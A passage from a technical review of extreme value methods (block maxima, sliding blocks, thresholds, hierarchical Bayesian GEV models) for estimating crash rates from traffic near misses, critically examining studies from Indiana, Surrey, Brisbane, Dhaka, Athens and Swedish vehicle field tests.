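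Fifty days contain 1,600 quarter-hour maxima, while each real intersection provided 32. With only one or two days of data at site 97901, using a single maximum per block could seriously overestimate the crash rate, and using the three worst PETs per block helped. Beyond five days, using three made little difference.

These figures are optimistic for real traffic because the simulation had no rush hours, weather or dependence between events. Songchitruksa and Tarko argued that changing conditions might affect the accuracy of an estimate but should hardly affect its precision. However, a model that accounts for changing conditions has more parameters to estimate.

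### Bias, variance and the speed of convergence

Real near misses need not follow a generalised Pareto distribution, so the maxima of short blocks may be far from their limiting form. The resulting error is a bias, so averaging over many repetitions does not remove it. Long blocks reduce the bias but leave few maxima, which increases the variance of the estimates from one sample to the next. The best block size for a given purpose minimises the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance.

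*Inference for heavy tailed stationary time series based on sliding blocks* (Bücher and Segers, 2017) tests block sizes from 2 to 50 on simulated samples of 1,000 observations, with 3,000 repetitions. Small blocks gave estimates with low variance but usually a larger bias. With independent observations, the bias was smallest for a Fréchet distribution, whose maxima are Fréchet at any block size, and largest for a Pareto distribution. An analyst with real data doesn't know the distribution, so they can't calculate the bias.

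The variance is easier to work out. Belzile and Davison calculated how much precision is lost by replacing every $m$ maxima with the largest of them when the shorter blocks were already long enough. The confidence interval for the shape becomes $\sqrt{m}$ times as wide, so merging months into years makes it about three and a half times as wide. The interval for a moderate return level, which a single observation has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding, grows by only 25% to 45%, because that level lies within the range of the merged maxima. An estimate far beyond the data depends more on the shape, so it can lose more precision. Belzile and Davison recommend the shortest blocks that give stable results.

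How short that can be depends on how fast the maxima converge. For independent exponential observations with mean 1, convergence is fast:

$$\Pr(M_n - \log n \le x) = \left(1 - \frac{e^{-x}}{n}\right)^n \to \exp(-e^{-x}).$$

The two sides differ by at most about $0.27/n$, or about a quarter of a percentage point with 100 observations in a block.

Normal observations have the same limit, with shape 0, but approach it "with extreme slowness", as Fisher and Tippett put it in a remark quoted in *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (2013). Peter Hall proved in 1979 that the gap shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log n$. No other choice of centring and scaling constants can improve that rate, as Lei, Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, explain. They also work out the exact cost of using the standard textbook constants, for which the largest gap is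 approximately

$$\frac{(\log\log n)^2}{16e\,\log n}.$$

Going from 100 observations per block to a million cuts $1/\log n$ only to a third, whereas $1/n$ falls by a factor of 10,000. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) attributes the slow convergence to rescaling a Poisson approximation into the Gumbel form. The approximation itself, which treats the number of very large normal values as a Poisson count, introduces an error of order $\log(n)/n$, which soon becomes negligible.

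Analysts usually estimate the shape instead of fixing it at 0, and this improves the fit considerably. An approximation that Richard Smith published in 1987 gives suitable GEV parameters for blocks of a particular size. Let $f$ be the density of a single observation and define

$$h(x) = \frac{-F(x)\log F(x)}{f(x)}.$$

The location $d$ is the level that a block maximum stays below with probability $1/e$, the scale is $h(d)$, and the shape is the slope $h'(d)$. For normal observations, the formula gives a shape of −0.16 with 30 observations per block, −0.10 with 300 and −0.04 with a million. For exponential observations, it gives 0.02 with 30 and 0.002 with 300. An estimated shape of −0.16 is therefore suitable for normal data in blocks of 30, not a sampling error, but it implies the wrong tail beyond the data.

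### A good fit with the wrong tail

The table compares the true distribution of the largest of 30 standard normal observations with the GEV distribution given by Smith's formula (location 1.84, scale 0.44, shape −0.16).

| Level | True frequency of a higher maximum | Frequency under the GEV |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 block in 5.9 | 1 in 6.0 |
| 3.0 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 30 |
| 3.5 | 1 in 144 | 1 in 290 |
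| 4.0 | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 10,600 |
| 4.5 | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 78 million |
| 5.0 | 1 in 116,000 | never |

Out of 100 block maxima, four would exceed 3.0 on average, while the GEV predicts that 3.3 would. No test could detect that difference in a sample of 100, and the fit would look excellent on a plot. If a collision corresponded to a value of 4.0, the estimated collision rate would be a tenth of the true rate. If it corresponded to 5.0, the estimated rate would be zero.

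A maximum likelihood fit would give somewhat different parameters, but the fitted curve would still fall below the true one far enough into the tail, because any GEV distribution with a negative shape parameter has an upper limit and the normal distribution has none.

Belzile and Davison plotted the same comparison for blocks of 30 normal observations and for a Weibull distribution whose maxima also converge slowly. At 30 observations, the GEV was almost indistinguishable from the true distribution. When they used the merging formula to extrapolate to blocks of 300, the peak stayed in the right place but the tail was visibly off. A GEV matched directly to blocks of 300 was again almost perfect. The GEV family could therefore describe either block size, and the error came from carrying the parameters from one to the other. An analyst does the same when using hourly maxima to estimate a yearly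 collision rate.

For normal data, the extrapolation makes extremes look too rare, but the one-day blocks of Californian wind gusts made them look too common. Because the error can go in either direction, an analyst can't correct for it by always adding a margin on the same side.

### Overlapping blocks

Cutting a record into separate blocks throws away information, because the result depends on where the cuts fall. Suppose that a record contains the values 3, 8, 2, 5, 1, 4, 2, 9, 7, 1, 3, 6 and that each block has four values. The usual method, called disjoint blocks, gives three maxima: 8, 9 and 7. The sliding-block method works as follows:

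1. Take the largest of the first four values, which is 8.
2. Move the window along by one value and take the largest again. The second to fifth values also give 8.
3. Continue to the end of the record. The nine maxima are 8, 8, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9, 9 and 7.
4. Fit the GEV distribution to all nine as if they were independent.
5. Calculate the uncertainty by a method that allows for the overlap.

The 5s come from a quiet stretch that the disjoint blocks missed because each disjoint block included a larger value. A record of $n$ observations has $n - r + 1$ sliding blocks of size $r$, compared with about $n/r$ disjoint ones. Most of the extra maxima are repeats, so a thousand sliding maxima provide far less information than a thousand independent ones. Skipping the last step makes the reported intervals much too narrow.

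For heavy-tailed data, Bücher and Segers proved that sliding blocks reduce the variance of the estimated tail parameter by more than 18% in large samples, the same reduction as collecting about 23% more disjoint blocks. For return levels, the variance falls by 11% for the level exceeded on average once in 50 blocks and by 15% for the level exceeded once in 10,000. Sliding blocks don't change the bias when the observations are independent, and the reduction in variance is the same however strongly successive observations are related. In their simulations, the estimates also fluctuated less as the block size changed, so an arbitrary choice between blocks of, say, 40 and 45 observations mattered less.

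Bücher and Zanger (2021), in *On the disjoint and sliding block maxima method*, tested a wider range of tails. They generated dependent observations with the autoregressive formula

$$Y_t = \phi Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh normal noise and $\phi$, between −0.75 and 0.75, determines how much of the previous value carries over. They then converted each $Y_t$ into a generalised Pareto value with a shape between −0.4 and 0.4. This let them vary the dependence and the tail separately, without changing the limiting shape of the maxima. Each block had 90 observations, roughly the number of days in a season, and each simulated record had between 10 and 100 blocks. They repeated each setting 5,000 times.

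When the shape parameter was zero or negative, sliding blocks always estimated it with a smaller mean squared error than disjoint blocks, and the improvement was largest in short records. When it was positive, sliding blocks helped little, and disjoint blocks sometimes did better in short records. This is because maxima from overlapping blocks resemble one another, which adds a bias when there are few blocks. Bücher and Zanger mostly removed this bias by changing the estimator to compare only maxima from blocks that do not overlap, but this requires a lot of computation.

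The strength of the dependence hardly changed this pattern, but it affected the true answer. At shape 0.4, the level exceeded once in 50 blocks was 69.2 for independent observations and 63.3 for $\phi = 0.75$. In theory, this kind of dependence has no effect on maxima in the limit, so the difference is another sign that 90 observations are too few for the limiting result to hold closely.

Nearly all the fitted shape parameters at the Indiana intersections were negative, the case in which sliding blocks help most. Bücher and Staud (2023), in *Limit theorems for non-degenerate U-statistics of block maxima for time series*, extended the theory to a broad class of estimators and proved that the large-sample variance with sliding blocks is never higher than with disjoint ones. But sliding blocks would not have narrowed the interval of 0 to 850 crashes enough to make it useful.

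Taking still more maxima from the same data can make the estimate worse. The all-block-maxima method takes the maximum of every possible set of $r$ observations, adjacent in time or not. *Extreme Value Analysis based on Blockwise Top-Two Order Statistics* (2025) compared several estimators of the shape parameter using blocks of 100 observations. The all-block-maxima method ranked third for independent data and was by far the worst for dependent data. Mixing observations from different times breaks up the clusters that occur in real blocks.

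### Records with gaps and changing seasons

Sliding blocks seem to require a stationary record, since otherwise a window may begin in one set of conditions and end in another. Bücher and Zanger studied a weaker condition, in which the record consists of separate seasons. Each season is stationary, and the seasons are independent and follow the same distribution. Summer temperatures roughly fit this condition, as does footage from a camera that records the same two hours every weekday.

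A sliding block may then contain the end of one season and the start of the next. Suppose a share $s$ of the block lies in the earlier season. If the maximum of a full block has distribution $G$, the maximum of that part has approximately the distribution $G^s$, and the maximum of the rest has $G^{1-s}$. The two parts are independent, so the distribution for the whole block is

$$G^s \times G^{1-s} = G.$$

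Large blocks that cross a boundary between seasons therefore behave like other large blocks. In the simulations with 90 observations per block, separate seasons gave very similar results to one continuous stationary record.

The argument fails if the distribution changes between seasons, because a block that spans two seasons then mixes their distributions. The analyst has to model the change first. Bücher and Zanger did this for daily summer temperatures at four German weather stations, with 65 to 72 years of data each. They let the location parameter rise with global mean temperature, subtracted the estimated trend from the daily values, and then took sliding maxima. With the trend treated as known, the 95% interval for the hundred-year return level was 8% to 23% narrower than with disjoint blocks. At Frankfurt, the interval's width fell from 3.34 to 2.56 degrees, and the estimated shape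 parameter moved from −0.14 to −0.25, a change larger than its standard error of about 0.09.

Gradual change within a season did less harm. In another simulation, the highest possible daily temperature rose and fell by about 3 degrees Celsius over the 90 days. The return-level estimates were about as accurate as without the change, and sliding blocks kept their advantage. However, the limiting shape parameter for independent days changed from −0.2 to −0.18, because only days near the seasonal peak could produce the very highest values. When a block covers a full cycle of conditions, its maximum can still follow a GEV distribution, but the shape parameter describes the mixture of conditions rather than any single moment in the cycle.

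### Choosing a block size in practice

With real data the true tail is unknown, so an analyst has to judge a block size indirectly. Published recommendations are not much help because they depend on the simulated distribution, and the analyst doesn't know what distribution the real data follow. *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (2025), which fits GEV distributions that vary with measured conditions, found that blocks of 25 to 50 observations generally worked well in its simulations. *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026) found a range of 30 to 70 in one simulated scenario and 35 to 110 in another, and still preferred natural block sizes where they exist.

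Both works chose these ranges using goodness-of-fit statistics, which measure how far the observed maxima lie from the fitted curve. Such checks are often too lenient because the analyst has fitted the curve to the same data. Belzile and Davison showed this using simulated samples of 100 observations and a confidence band that should contain the whole plotted curve half the time. The band contained the curve in 50.5% of samples when they used the true parameters, but in 97.6% when they estimated the parameters from each sample. The remedy is to simulate new samples from the fitted model, refit the model to each one, and adjust the band's width until it has the right coverage.

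Even a corrected check tests the fit only over the observed range. The weekly fit to the Abisko rainfall data passed such a check once low values were censored. But the weekly and four-weekly maxima did not match under the merging formula, with p-values below 0.001. The weekly fit also gave a rather higher probability of the rainfall that triggers landslides, 69.9 millimetres in three days, than the four-weekly fit (0.9% a summer) or the whole-summer fit (0.8%).

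An older check is to plot the estimated shape against block size and look for where it levels off. Neighbouring estimates use mostly the same data, so a flat stretch is weaker evidence than it seems. Slow convergence can also look like no change. For normal data, increasing the block size from 30 to 120 observations changes the shape in Smith's formula from −0.16 to −0.12. That change is too small to detect in the German temperature records, which cover about 70 summers each.

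The merging test compares short blocks with longer ones, so it checks extrapolation directly, at least over a short distance. It also works for blocks that are not periods of time. For example, an analyst can treat each encounter between vehicles as a block and merge encounters into groups. Belzile and Davison suggest starting with the shortest reasonable block and lengthening it until the test no longer rejects.

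They tried three versions of the test, and the most powerful in their simulations allowed only one parameter to differ. The versions disagreed when they compared two-day with eight-day maximum wind gusts. Those with one and two free parameters gave p-values of 0.13 and 0.30, while the one with three decisively rejected two-day blocks. A pass may simply mean that there were too few blocks to detect a problem. The test also assumes a stationary series. If the GEV parameters vary with traffic or weather, it is unclear whether the merging formula should hold for the maxima as a whole or only under fixed conditions.

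The parametric bootstrap simulates data from the fitted model to show how much the estimates would vary if the model were correct. Bücher and Zanger generated 10,000 artificial temperature records for each station and re-estimated the warming trend in each, so their intervals included the uncertainty in the trend. Such intervals don't account for error in the model itself. In the normal example above, every artificial record would come from a curve with an upper limit, although the real data have none. A more demanding test simulates the individual events from several plausible distributions, including slowly converging ones, and measures how far the estimated collision rate is from the true one.

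With a long enough record, an analyst can also test predictions on later blocks. Bücher and Segers did this for the S&P 500 share index. They fitted quarterly maxima from ten years of daily returns, predicted the losses that the quarterly maximum should exceed once in 20, 40 or 80 quarters, and checked whether the next quarter exceeded them. Moving the ten-year window forward gave 160 checks for each level. They expected 8, 4 and 2 exceedances and found 10, 7 and 1, differences that chance could explain. Such a test needs levels that later blocks sometimes exceed, so it can't check predictions about collisions in a log that contains none.

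## Signalised intersections in Canada and Australia: models whose parameters change with traffic

Songchitruksa and Tarko fitted a separate model to each Indiana intersection, using 32 quarter-hour blocks of film. Later researchers used one cycle of the traffic lights as the block, which gives many more maxima from the same film, and fitted several intersections together so that the estimates for each could draw on data from the others. Much of this work used near misses that software extracted from video of a few intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, and in Brisbane.

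### The signal cycle as a block

In every signal cycle, cars stop at the red light, a queue forms, and the green light releases it. A block of one cycle therefore always contains the same sequence of situations, while a 15-minute block may begin or end partway through the sequence. Traffic measurements such as queue size are also naturally made per cycle.

Signal cycles are short, so each block contains few conflicts. Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold*, used 11 hours of video from three Surrey intersections, which contained 328 cycles of about two minutes each. They report 3,310 conflicts, meaning rear-end encounters with a PET below four seconds, but their totals for the three sites add up to only 1,920. The average cycle therefore had about ten conflicts or about six, depending on which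 total is correct, while Songchitruksa and Tarko recommended at least ten per block. Short blocks also require a long extrapolation. At twelve hours of daylight a day, a year contains about 130,000 two-minute cycles, so one crash a year means one crash in 130,000 blocks.

Twenty-minute blocks would contain 60 to 100 conflicts each, but 11 hours would yield only 33 maxima. Each block would also cover about ten signal cycles with different traffic, so the analyst would have to relate the worst near miss to average conditions rather than the conditions in which it happened.

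Successive short blocks may not be independent either. The data for *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* were the shortest PETs in each ten-minute block, and neighbouring values were clearly related, even among the most extreme. Two-minute blocks are likely to have the same problem. A model that includes traffic conditions can account for part of this dependence, but any remaining dependence makes the reported intervals too narrow.

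### A model in three layers

In *Bayesian hierarchical modeling of the non-stationary traffic conflict extremes for crash estimation*, Zheng, Sayed and Essa (2019) set out the structure that many later studies use. They applied it to four intersections in Surrey, using one signal cycle as the block and modified time to collision as the severity score. This score accounts for the vehicles' acceleration as well as their speed.

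The first layer describes the data. The block maximum $z_{ij}$ in cycle $i$ at site $j$ follows a GEV distribution with its own location and scale:

$$z_{ij} \sim \text{GEV}(\mu_{ij}, \sigma_{ij}, \xi_j).$$

The second layer relates these parameters to the traffic and the site:

$$\mu_{ij} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 X_{ij} + \varepsilon_j, \qquad \log\sigma_{ij} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 X_{ij} + \delta_j, \qquad \xi_j = \xi_0 + \eta_j.$$

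Here $X_{ij}$ is a measured condition such as traffic volume, and a model can include several. The terms $\varepsilon_j$, $\delta_j$ and $\eta_j$ are the same for every cycle at a site but differ between sites. They come from normal distributions with mean zero and spreads that the analyst estimates. The shape parameter usually has no traffic term because it is hard to estimate even as a constant.

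The third layer gives each remaining unknown a prior distribution, which represents what the analyst assumes before seeing the data. Most of these priors are almost flat. Yue and colleagues allowed the shape parameter to take any value between −1 and 1, based on earlier road safety studies.

The site terms are what let intersections share information. Suppose the film from one site gives a shape of $x$ with standard error $e$, while shapes across all sites have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. If the errors are roughly normal, the combined estimate is

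$$\frac{x/e^2 + m/s^2}{1/e^2 + 1/s^2}.$$

If $x = 0.1$, $m = -0.2$, and both $e$ and $s$ are 0.1, the combined shape is −0.05. At the invented intersection with location −2.0 and scale 0.4, changing the shape from 0.1 to −0.05 lowers the estimate from 76 collisions a year to 14. If $s$ were 0.05 instead, the shape would be −0.14 and the estimate would be less than one collision a year. The estimate can therefore depend heavily on $s$, but three or four sites provide little information about it. Pooling can also hide an unusually dangerous site.

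The analyst fits all three layers at once by simulation, which produces thousands of plausible sets of parameters. Each set gives a collision probability for every observed cycle. The analyst adds these probabilities across cycles and scales the total to a longer period, as in Indiana.

Zheng, Sayed and Essa compared a stationary model with versions in which the location parameter, the scale parameter or both varied with traffic conditions. The version in which both varied fitted best. It also gave more precise crash estimates than separate models for each site, which they attributed to sharing information across sites.

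### Traffic, site differences and drift

The measured conditions in these models are usually traffic volume, shock wave area (the size and duration of the queue), and platoon ratio (how well the arrival of groups of cars coincides with the green light).

Intersections also differ in ways that nobody measured, such as a hidden driveway or a confusing lane marking. The site terms account for differences that only raise or lower the parameters. But heavy traffic may be more dangerous at one site than at another, so *Random parameters Bayesian hierarchical modeling* lets the coefficients vary between sites too. It also uses other near-miss measures, including TTC and PET, to explain the modified TTC. These measures describe many of the same encounters, so they can improve the fit without showing that traffic conditions had changed. The count of short PETs in Indiana could do the same.

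Neither approach accounts for gradual change at one site. Drivers may learn to anticipate a signal, so that the same traffic becomes more dangerous over several months. A dynamic model allows for this by letting a parameter evolve:

$$\mu_t = \theta_t + \alpha_1 X_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \omega_t,$$

where $\omega_t$ is a small random change. Fu and Sayed proposed a dynamic threshold model for traffic in 2023, which Yue and colleagues cite. Such models are better suited to tracking current risk than to predicting it far ahead. If the typical change is 0.01 seconds per two-minute cycle, the uncertainty in $\theta$ grows to 0.19 seconds after one day of daylight and to 3.6 seconds after a year. By then it is larger than most of the near misses.

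A deployment log can contain all of these changes. The operator may record the type of task but not how staff differ between customers, and users may gradually learn to rely on the system more.

### Seven models and 36 crashes in Dhaka

*Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* allows a direct comparison between stationary and non-stationary models. It used two hours of peak-time video from each of nine intersections in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where cars, rickshaws and pedestrians share the road without clear lanes. The video covered 238 signal cycles and about 141,000 vehicle-pedestrian encounters with a PET below five seconds, almost 600 per cycle. Police recorded 36 daytime pedestrian crashes at these intersections from 2016 to 2020.

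The study compared linear links between traffic and the GEV parameters with non-linear ones, in which a condition $X$ contributes $\alpha_1 X^\theta$ and the exponent $\theta$ is also estimated. It ranked the models by the deviance information criterion (DIC), which adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of how badly a model fits the data, so lower values are better. Yue and colleagues treat differences below 5 as unimportant and those above 10 as decisive.

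| Traffic conditions included in | Link | DIC | Estimated crashes, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither parameter (stationary) | none | 7,164 | 0 |
| Location | linear | 7,125 | 137 |
| Scale | log-linear | 16,720 | 26 |
| Location and scale | linear, log-linear | 7,087 | 698 |
| Location | non-linear | 7,062 | 41 |
| Location and scale | non-linear, log-linear | 7,064 | 566 |
| Location and scale | both non-linear | 15,470 | 79 |

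The model with the lowest DIC gives 41 crashes, close to the recorded 36, and the study concludes that non-linear links work better. But the model with the second-lowest DIC fits practically as well and gives 566 crashes. The model with by far the worst DIC gives 26, the second most accurate estimate.

These estimates also include a large correction. Without it, the best model predicted 388,392 crashes in five years, or more than 200 a day. The study attributes this to pedestrians in Dhaka, who habitually accept short gaps. It therefore subtracts the average risk plus 1.45 standard deviations from each cycle's risk and counts only what is left. This reduces the best model's total by a factor of almost 10,000, and the study advises other researchers to adjust the 1.45 to their own circumstances. The stationary model's estimate is zero because it gives every cycle at a site the same risk, so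 subtracting the average leaves nothing to count.

The huge uncorrected figure may come less from habitual risk-taking than from how the study fitted its data. The fitted locations are about +2 seconds, but negated post-encroachment times (PETs) can't be positive, so the study may have fitted PETs without negating them. With a location of +2.3 seconds, the usual formula gives a crash in more than 80% of signal cycles. The published PETs for individual cycles, which range from 1.76 to 2.82 seconds, also look like averages rather than each cycle's shortest gap, because each cycle has hundreds of encounters. The close match with 36 crashes is therefore poor evidence for block maxima.

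The best model gives little evidence about which conditions are dangerous, since the 95% interval for each of its seven traffic coefficients includes zero. The study's conclusion that faster walking reduces risk is based on a negative coefficient. However, the estimated exponent is also negative, so the term $-0.12\,X^{-1.027}$ rises as pedestrians walk faster, which would increase the risk under the study's own risk formula.

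### How many hours of video are enough

In *A Bayesian generalised extreme value model to estimate real-time pedestrian crash risks*, Ali, Haque and Mannering (2023) had much more video, 144 hours from three intersections in Queensland. They used signal cycles as blocks and PET as the severity score, and considered their estimates reasonable compared with historical crash records.

Nazir, Ali and Haque (2024), in *Effects of sample size on pedestrian crash risk estimation from traffic conflicts*, examined how much video such a model needs. They also used pedestrian conflicts from 144 hours of video of three Brisbane intersections, probably the same recordings. They took ten smaller samples, each with equal amounts of data from the three sites, and fitted non-stationary block maxima and threshold models to each. Sample size affected the average crash estimate, the width of the interval and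 the error. Larger samples generally helped, though not at a steady rate. The threshold models were more stable and less sensitive to sample size than the block maxima models, and they performed better, so they needed less video.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How long is long enough for traffic conflict observation*, looked for the minimum observation time needed at an intersection in Harbin, China. They recorded about 50 hours of traffic with lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses. They then fitted threshold models to increasing amounts of data and checked when the estimated yearly crashes and the return level stabilised. This took between 15 and more than 45 hours of data, and longer where conflicts were rarer. Pooling generally shortened the time needed, especially with fewer than ten conflicts an hour.

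Songchitruksa and Tarko recommended a longer period of 400 hours (50 eight-hour days), but they wanted to match the precision of four years of crash records. The Harbin study's aim was an estimate that more data would hardly change. An estimate can stop changing and still be wrong if the model is wrong or the weather stays the same throughout filming. Fifty hours of recording is also too little to show whether an estimate that settles after 45 hours would stay settled.

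An analyst who needs more data can film the same intersection for longer or add other intersections. Fu and Sayed (2023), in *Identification of adequate sample size for conflict-based crash risk evaluation*, compared the two using block maxima from four Surrey sites. For non-stationary models, longer filming gave a better fit and more accurate and precise crash estimates than adding sites. They suspect that unmeasured differences between sites reduced the benefit of combining them. This is compatible with the benefits of pooling found in the other studies, because data from other sites can improve estimates based on a short record even if the same amount of extra filming at the site of interest would improve them more.

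### Blocks or thresholds

*A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* (Niu, Sayed and colleagues, 2024) compared block maxima, r-largest and threshold models within one non-stationary framework, using data from four Surrey intersections and two severity scores, modified TTC and PET. When each score was modelled separately, whether blocks or thresholds performed better depended on the score. When both were modelled together, a threshold that changed with conditions gave the best overall accuracy. Such thresholds also did better than fixed ones. Using several of the largest values in each block, instead of only the maximum, improved predictions, particularly when there were few extreme conflicts.

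The ranking may change because the number of serious events per block varies. Suppose these events occur independently, with an average of $\lambda$ per signal cycle. Then a share $e^{-\lambda}$ of cycles contains no serious events, and the block maxima include a share $(1-e^{-\lambda})/\lambda$ of all serious events. If $\lambda = 0.5$, 61% of the maxima come from cycles without a serious event, and these mild values can distort the fitted tail, as in the Indiana simulation. If $\lambda = 5$, almost every cycle has a serious event, but the block method discards 80% of the serious events. Two severity scores can identify different numbers of events in the same film, so the block method can have different weaknesses with each score. Thresholds avoid both problems if they are set at a suitable level.

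*A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation* (Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026) compared block maxima and threshold models using four hours of video from a pedestrian crossing in Athens. The block maxima model gave 1.90 crashes a year and the threshold model 0.57, compared with an observed rate of 0.571. Both models' risks were converted into crash rates by a step called anchor calibration, which seems to have used the observed crashes. Each published crash rate is about 27 or 28 times the corresponding risk, and the same factor turns the threshold model's risk into the observed rate. The 95% interval for the Bayesian threshold model, 0.156 to 1.463, is also identical to the interval for the observed rate. If the calibration did use the observed crashes, the match is not independent evidence for the threshold model. The block model's risk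 also refers to a block, while the threshold model's refers to a single encounter, so their conversion factors should differ.

### A close fit with the wrong number of crashes

Yue and colleagues' Surrey results show how much a threshold model can depend on the choice of threshold. They compared three ways of choosing it. In the graphical method, the analyst looks for a range of thresholds over which the fitted parameters are stable. Quantile regression lets the threshold vary with traffic so that a fixed share of conflicts, here 15%, lies beyond it. Their own hybrid method fits one distribution to ordinary conflicts and a generalised Pareto distribution to extreme ones, and estimates the threshold as the point where the two meet. They tried five distributions for the ordinary conflicts, and all the models varied with traffic.

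| Model | DIC | 72 Ave and 128 St | 72 Ave and 132 St | Fraser Hwy and 168 St |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed crashes per year, 2013–2015 | | 4.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Hybrid, lognormal | about 3,490 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Hybrid, gamma | 4,468 | 13.2 | 2.7 | 130.5 |
| Hybrid, normal | 6,953 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Hybrid, Cauchy | 6,964 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 110.6 |
| Hybrid, logistic | 7,281 | 37.6 | 0.8 | 56.0 |
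| Graphical threshold | not comparable | 23.8 | 0.2 | 357.2 |
| Quantile regression | not comparable | 44.1 | 6.5 | 198.8 |

The lognormal version has the lowest DIC and the most accurate estimates overall. However, the gamma version is much less accurate than the normal version at every site, despite having a much lower DIC. Yue and colleagues also measured the gap between each fitted curve and the observed PETs for the lognormal, graphical and quantile regression methods. Quantile regression had the smallest gap at all three sites, but its crash estimates were about nine to sixty times the observed rates.

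As in the simulations, a model can fit the common near misses closely and still get the tail wrong, and the tail determines the crash rate. A model's DIC can improve by hundreds of points because it describes ordinary traffic better, even if its estimate of the tail does not improve.

Even the success of the lognormal version is fragile. Its threshold classed 1,826 of the 3,310 reported conflicts as extreme, more than half, although the theory behind the generalised Pareto distribution applies to high thresholds. With the published average coefficients and average traffic, the fitted tail for 72 Avenue and 128 Street ends about 0.01 seconds short of a collision, so those values alone would give no crashes. The estimate of 5.3 comes from other plausible sets of parameters, in which the tail extends past zero, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 52.

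In *How many are enough*, Arun, Haque and colleagues (2022) combined several severity scores in threshold models of rear-end crashes at three Brisbane intersections. Accuracy did not necessarily improve in proportion to the number of scores, and they recommend choosing a few compatible ones.

### Letting a neural network set the parameters

A linear link assumes that each additional car changes the location parameter by the same amount. This may be wrong if light traffic is safe, moderate traffic is dangerous and a jam is slow enough to be safe again. Recent studies have trained neural networks to produce the GEV parameters instead of choosing another formula.

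*NsBM-GAT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for individual vehicles. The researchers filmed motorway traffic in Nanjing with drones for three years and captured 100 crashes. Their network takes the movements of a vehicle and the six around it, and produces one GEV distribution for crash conditions and another for normal conditions. If the two differ by more than a set amount, the system issues a warning. The network was trained on crashes where traffic merges and tested on crashes where lanes cross, which it predicted better than existing models did. In one example, it gave a warning 1.9 seconds before the crash.

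This is a stronger test than comparing fits on the training data because it uses real crashes from a different kind of road. But the system learns to recognise the last seconds before a crash, which doesn't give an estimate of how many crashes to expect in a year. Training also required recordings of crashes, and block maxima models originally appealed to analysts because they didn't need any.

In *A Bayesian deep learning-driven framework integrating non-stationary generalized extreme value parameterization*, Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied only intersections, using a neural network that estimates the GEV parameters for the next signal cycle from traffic in previous cycles. At a single intersection, the network fitted rear-end conflicts better than a hierarchical GEV model and improved estimates of crash risk one cycle ahead. However, nobody can observe the true crash risk of a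 single cycle. An analyst can check the predicted distributions against the near misses that follow, but this mostly tests the predictions for ordinary near misses.

### Forecasting with a model that depends on traffic

Recent traffic is a good guide for a forecast one cycle ahead, but a yearly estimate needs the traffic for the whole year. Scaling up the observed risk avoids the need for this data only if the filmed cycles are assumed to be typical. At 72 Avenue and 132 Street, Yue and colleagues estimated the daytime crash rate from three hours of film taken on one morning in April 2012, then compared the estimate with crashes from 2013 to 2015. Their model could adjust for a different queue, but the film did not show how often longer queues would form in those years.

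An analyst with separate traffic counts can improve the estimate by calculating the risk under each set of conditions and weighting it by how often those conditions occur. The weighting has to include rare, dangerous conditions, which may contribute much of the total risk. If these are outside the range of conditions filmed, the analyst has to extrapolate the relationship between traffic and risk as well as the tail of the distribution. Linear and non-linear relationships that agree within the observed range can differ widely outside it.

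The relationship between traffic volume and close calls also has to stay the same. If the city gives turning cars their own green light, the same volume may produce far fewer close calls, and the old coefficient will overstate the risk.

In *A real-time crash risk estimation framework for signalized intersections*, Ali, Haque and Washington (2022) fitted a model to signal-cycle maxima from 96 hours of video at a Brisbane intersection, letting the location parameter vary with traffic volume. They classed a cycle as risky if its fitted tail extended past zero and as safe otherwise. As a check, they compared the fitted distributions of the two groups and found a significant difference. But the model gives cycles different distributions whenever their traffic differs, so a difference would be expected even if risky cycles had no more crashes than safe ones.

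A better check would be to fit the model to some days and predict the maxima on later days, using the traffic that actually occurred. Repeating this with forecast traffic would show how much accuracy is lost when future conditions are unknown. Leaving an entire intersection out of the fitting would test whether the links between traffic and the model's parameters apply elsewhere. To test the crash estimates themselves, the analyst would have to fix the threshold, the links and any correction before looking at the crash records, and then compare the estimates with enough crashes to reveal an error.

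## Chalmers and Volvo field tests: choosing the severity score

Radar and cameras mounted on a car record one vehicle in many places, unlike the intersection studies, which filmed many vehicles in one place. Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson (2018), in *TRUST-ME*, describe a Swedish project that used records from such on-board sensors to estimate how often a car runs into the one in front. The partners were Volvo Cars, the driving-software company Zenuity and Chalmers University of Technology.

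The team estimated that German drivers cause a rear-end collision about once every 3.85 million kilometres. A manufacturer that only counts collisions would need about 11.5 million kilometres without one to show, with 95% confidence, that an automated car does no worse. It would have to start again with every new version of the software. The team hoped that using near misses would shorten this distance, and tested the idea on human drivers, for whom crash records exist.

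### From sensor readings to a distance between collisions

The project's three papers all used peaks over threshold, not block maxima. The sensors took 40 readings a second, and Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, prefers thresholds for continuous records because they keep more of the data. The procedure was as follows:

1. At each instant, calculate a severity score for every vehicle ahead in the same lane and keep the most dangerous value.
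2. Pick out the peaks in this series, at least 30 seconds apart.
3. Watch the video of the most extreme peaks and discard those caused by sensor errors.
4. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the peaks above a threshold $u$.

If $k$ peaks exceed the threshold in $m$ kilometres, and a collision corresponds to the score $x_c$, the estimated distance between collisions is

$$D = \frac{m}{k\,\{1 - H(x_c - u)\}},$$

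where $1 - H(x_c - u)$ is the fitted chance that a peak above the threshold reaches $x_c$.

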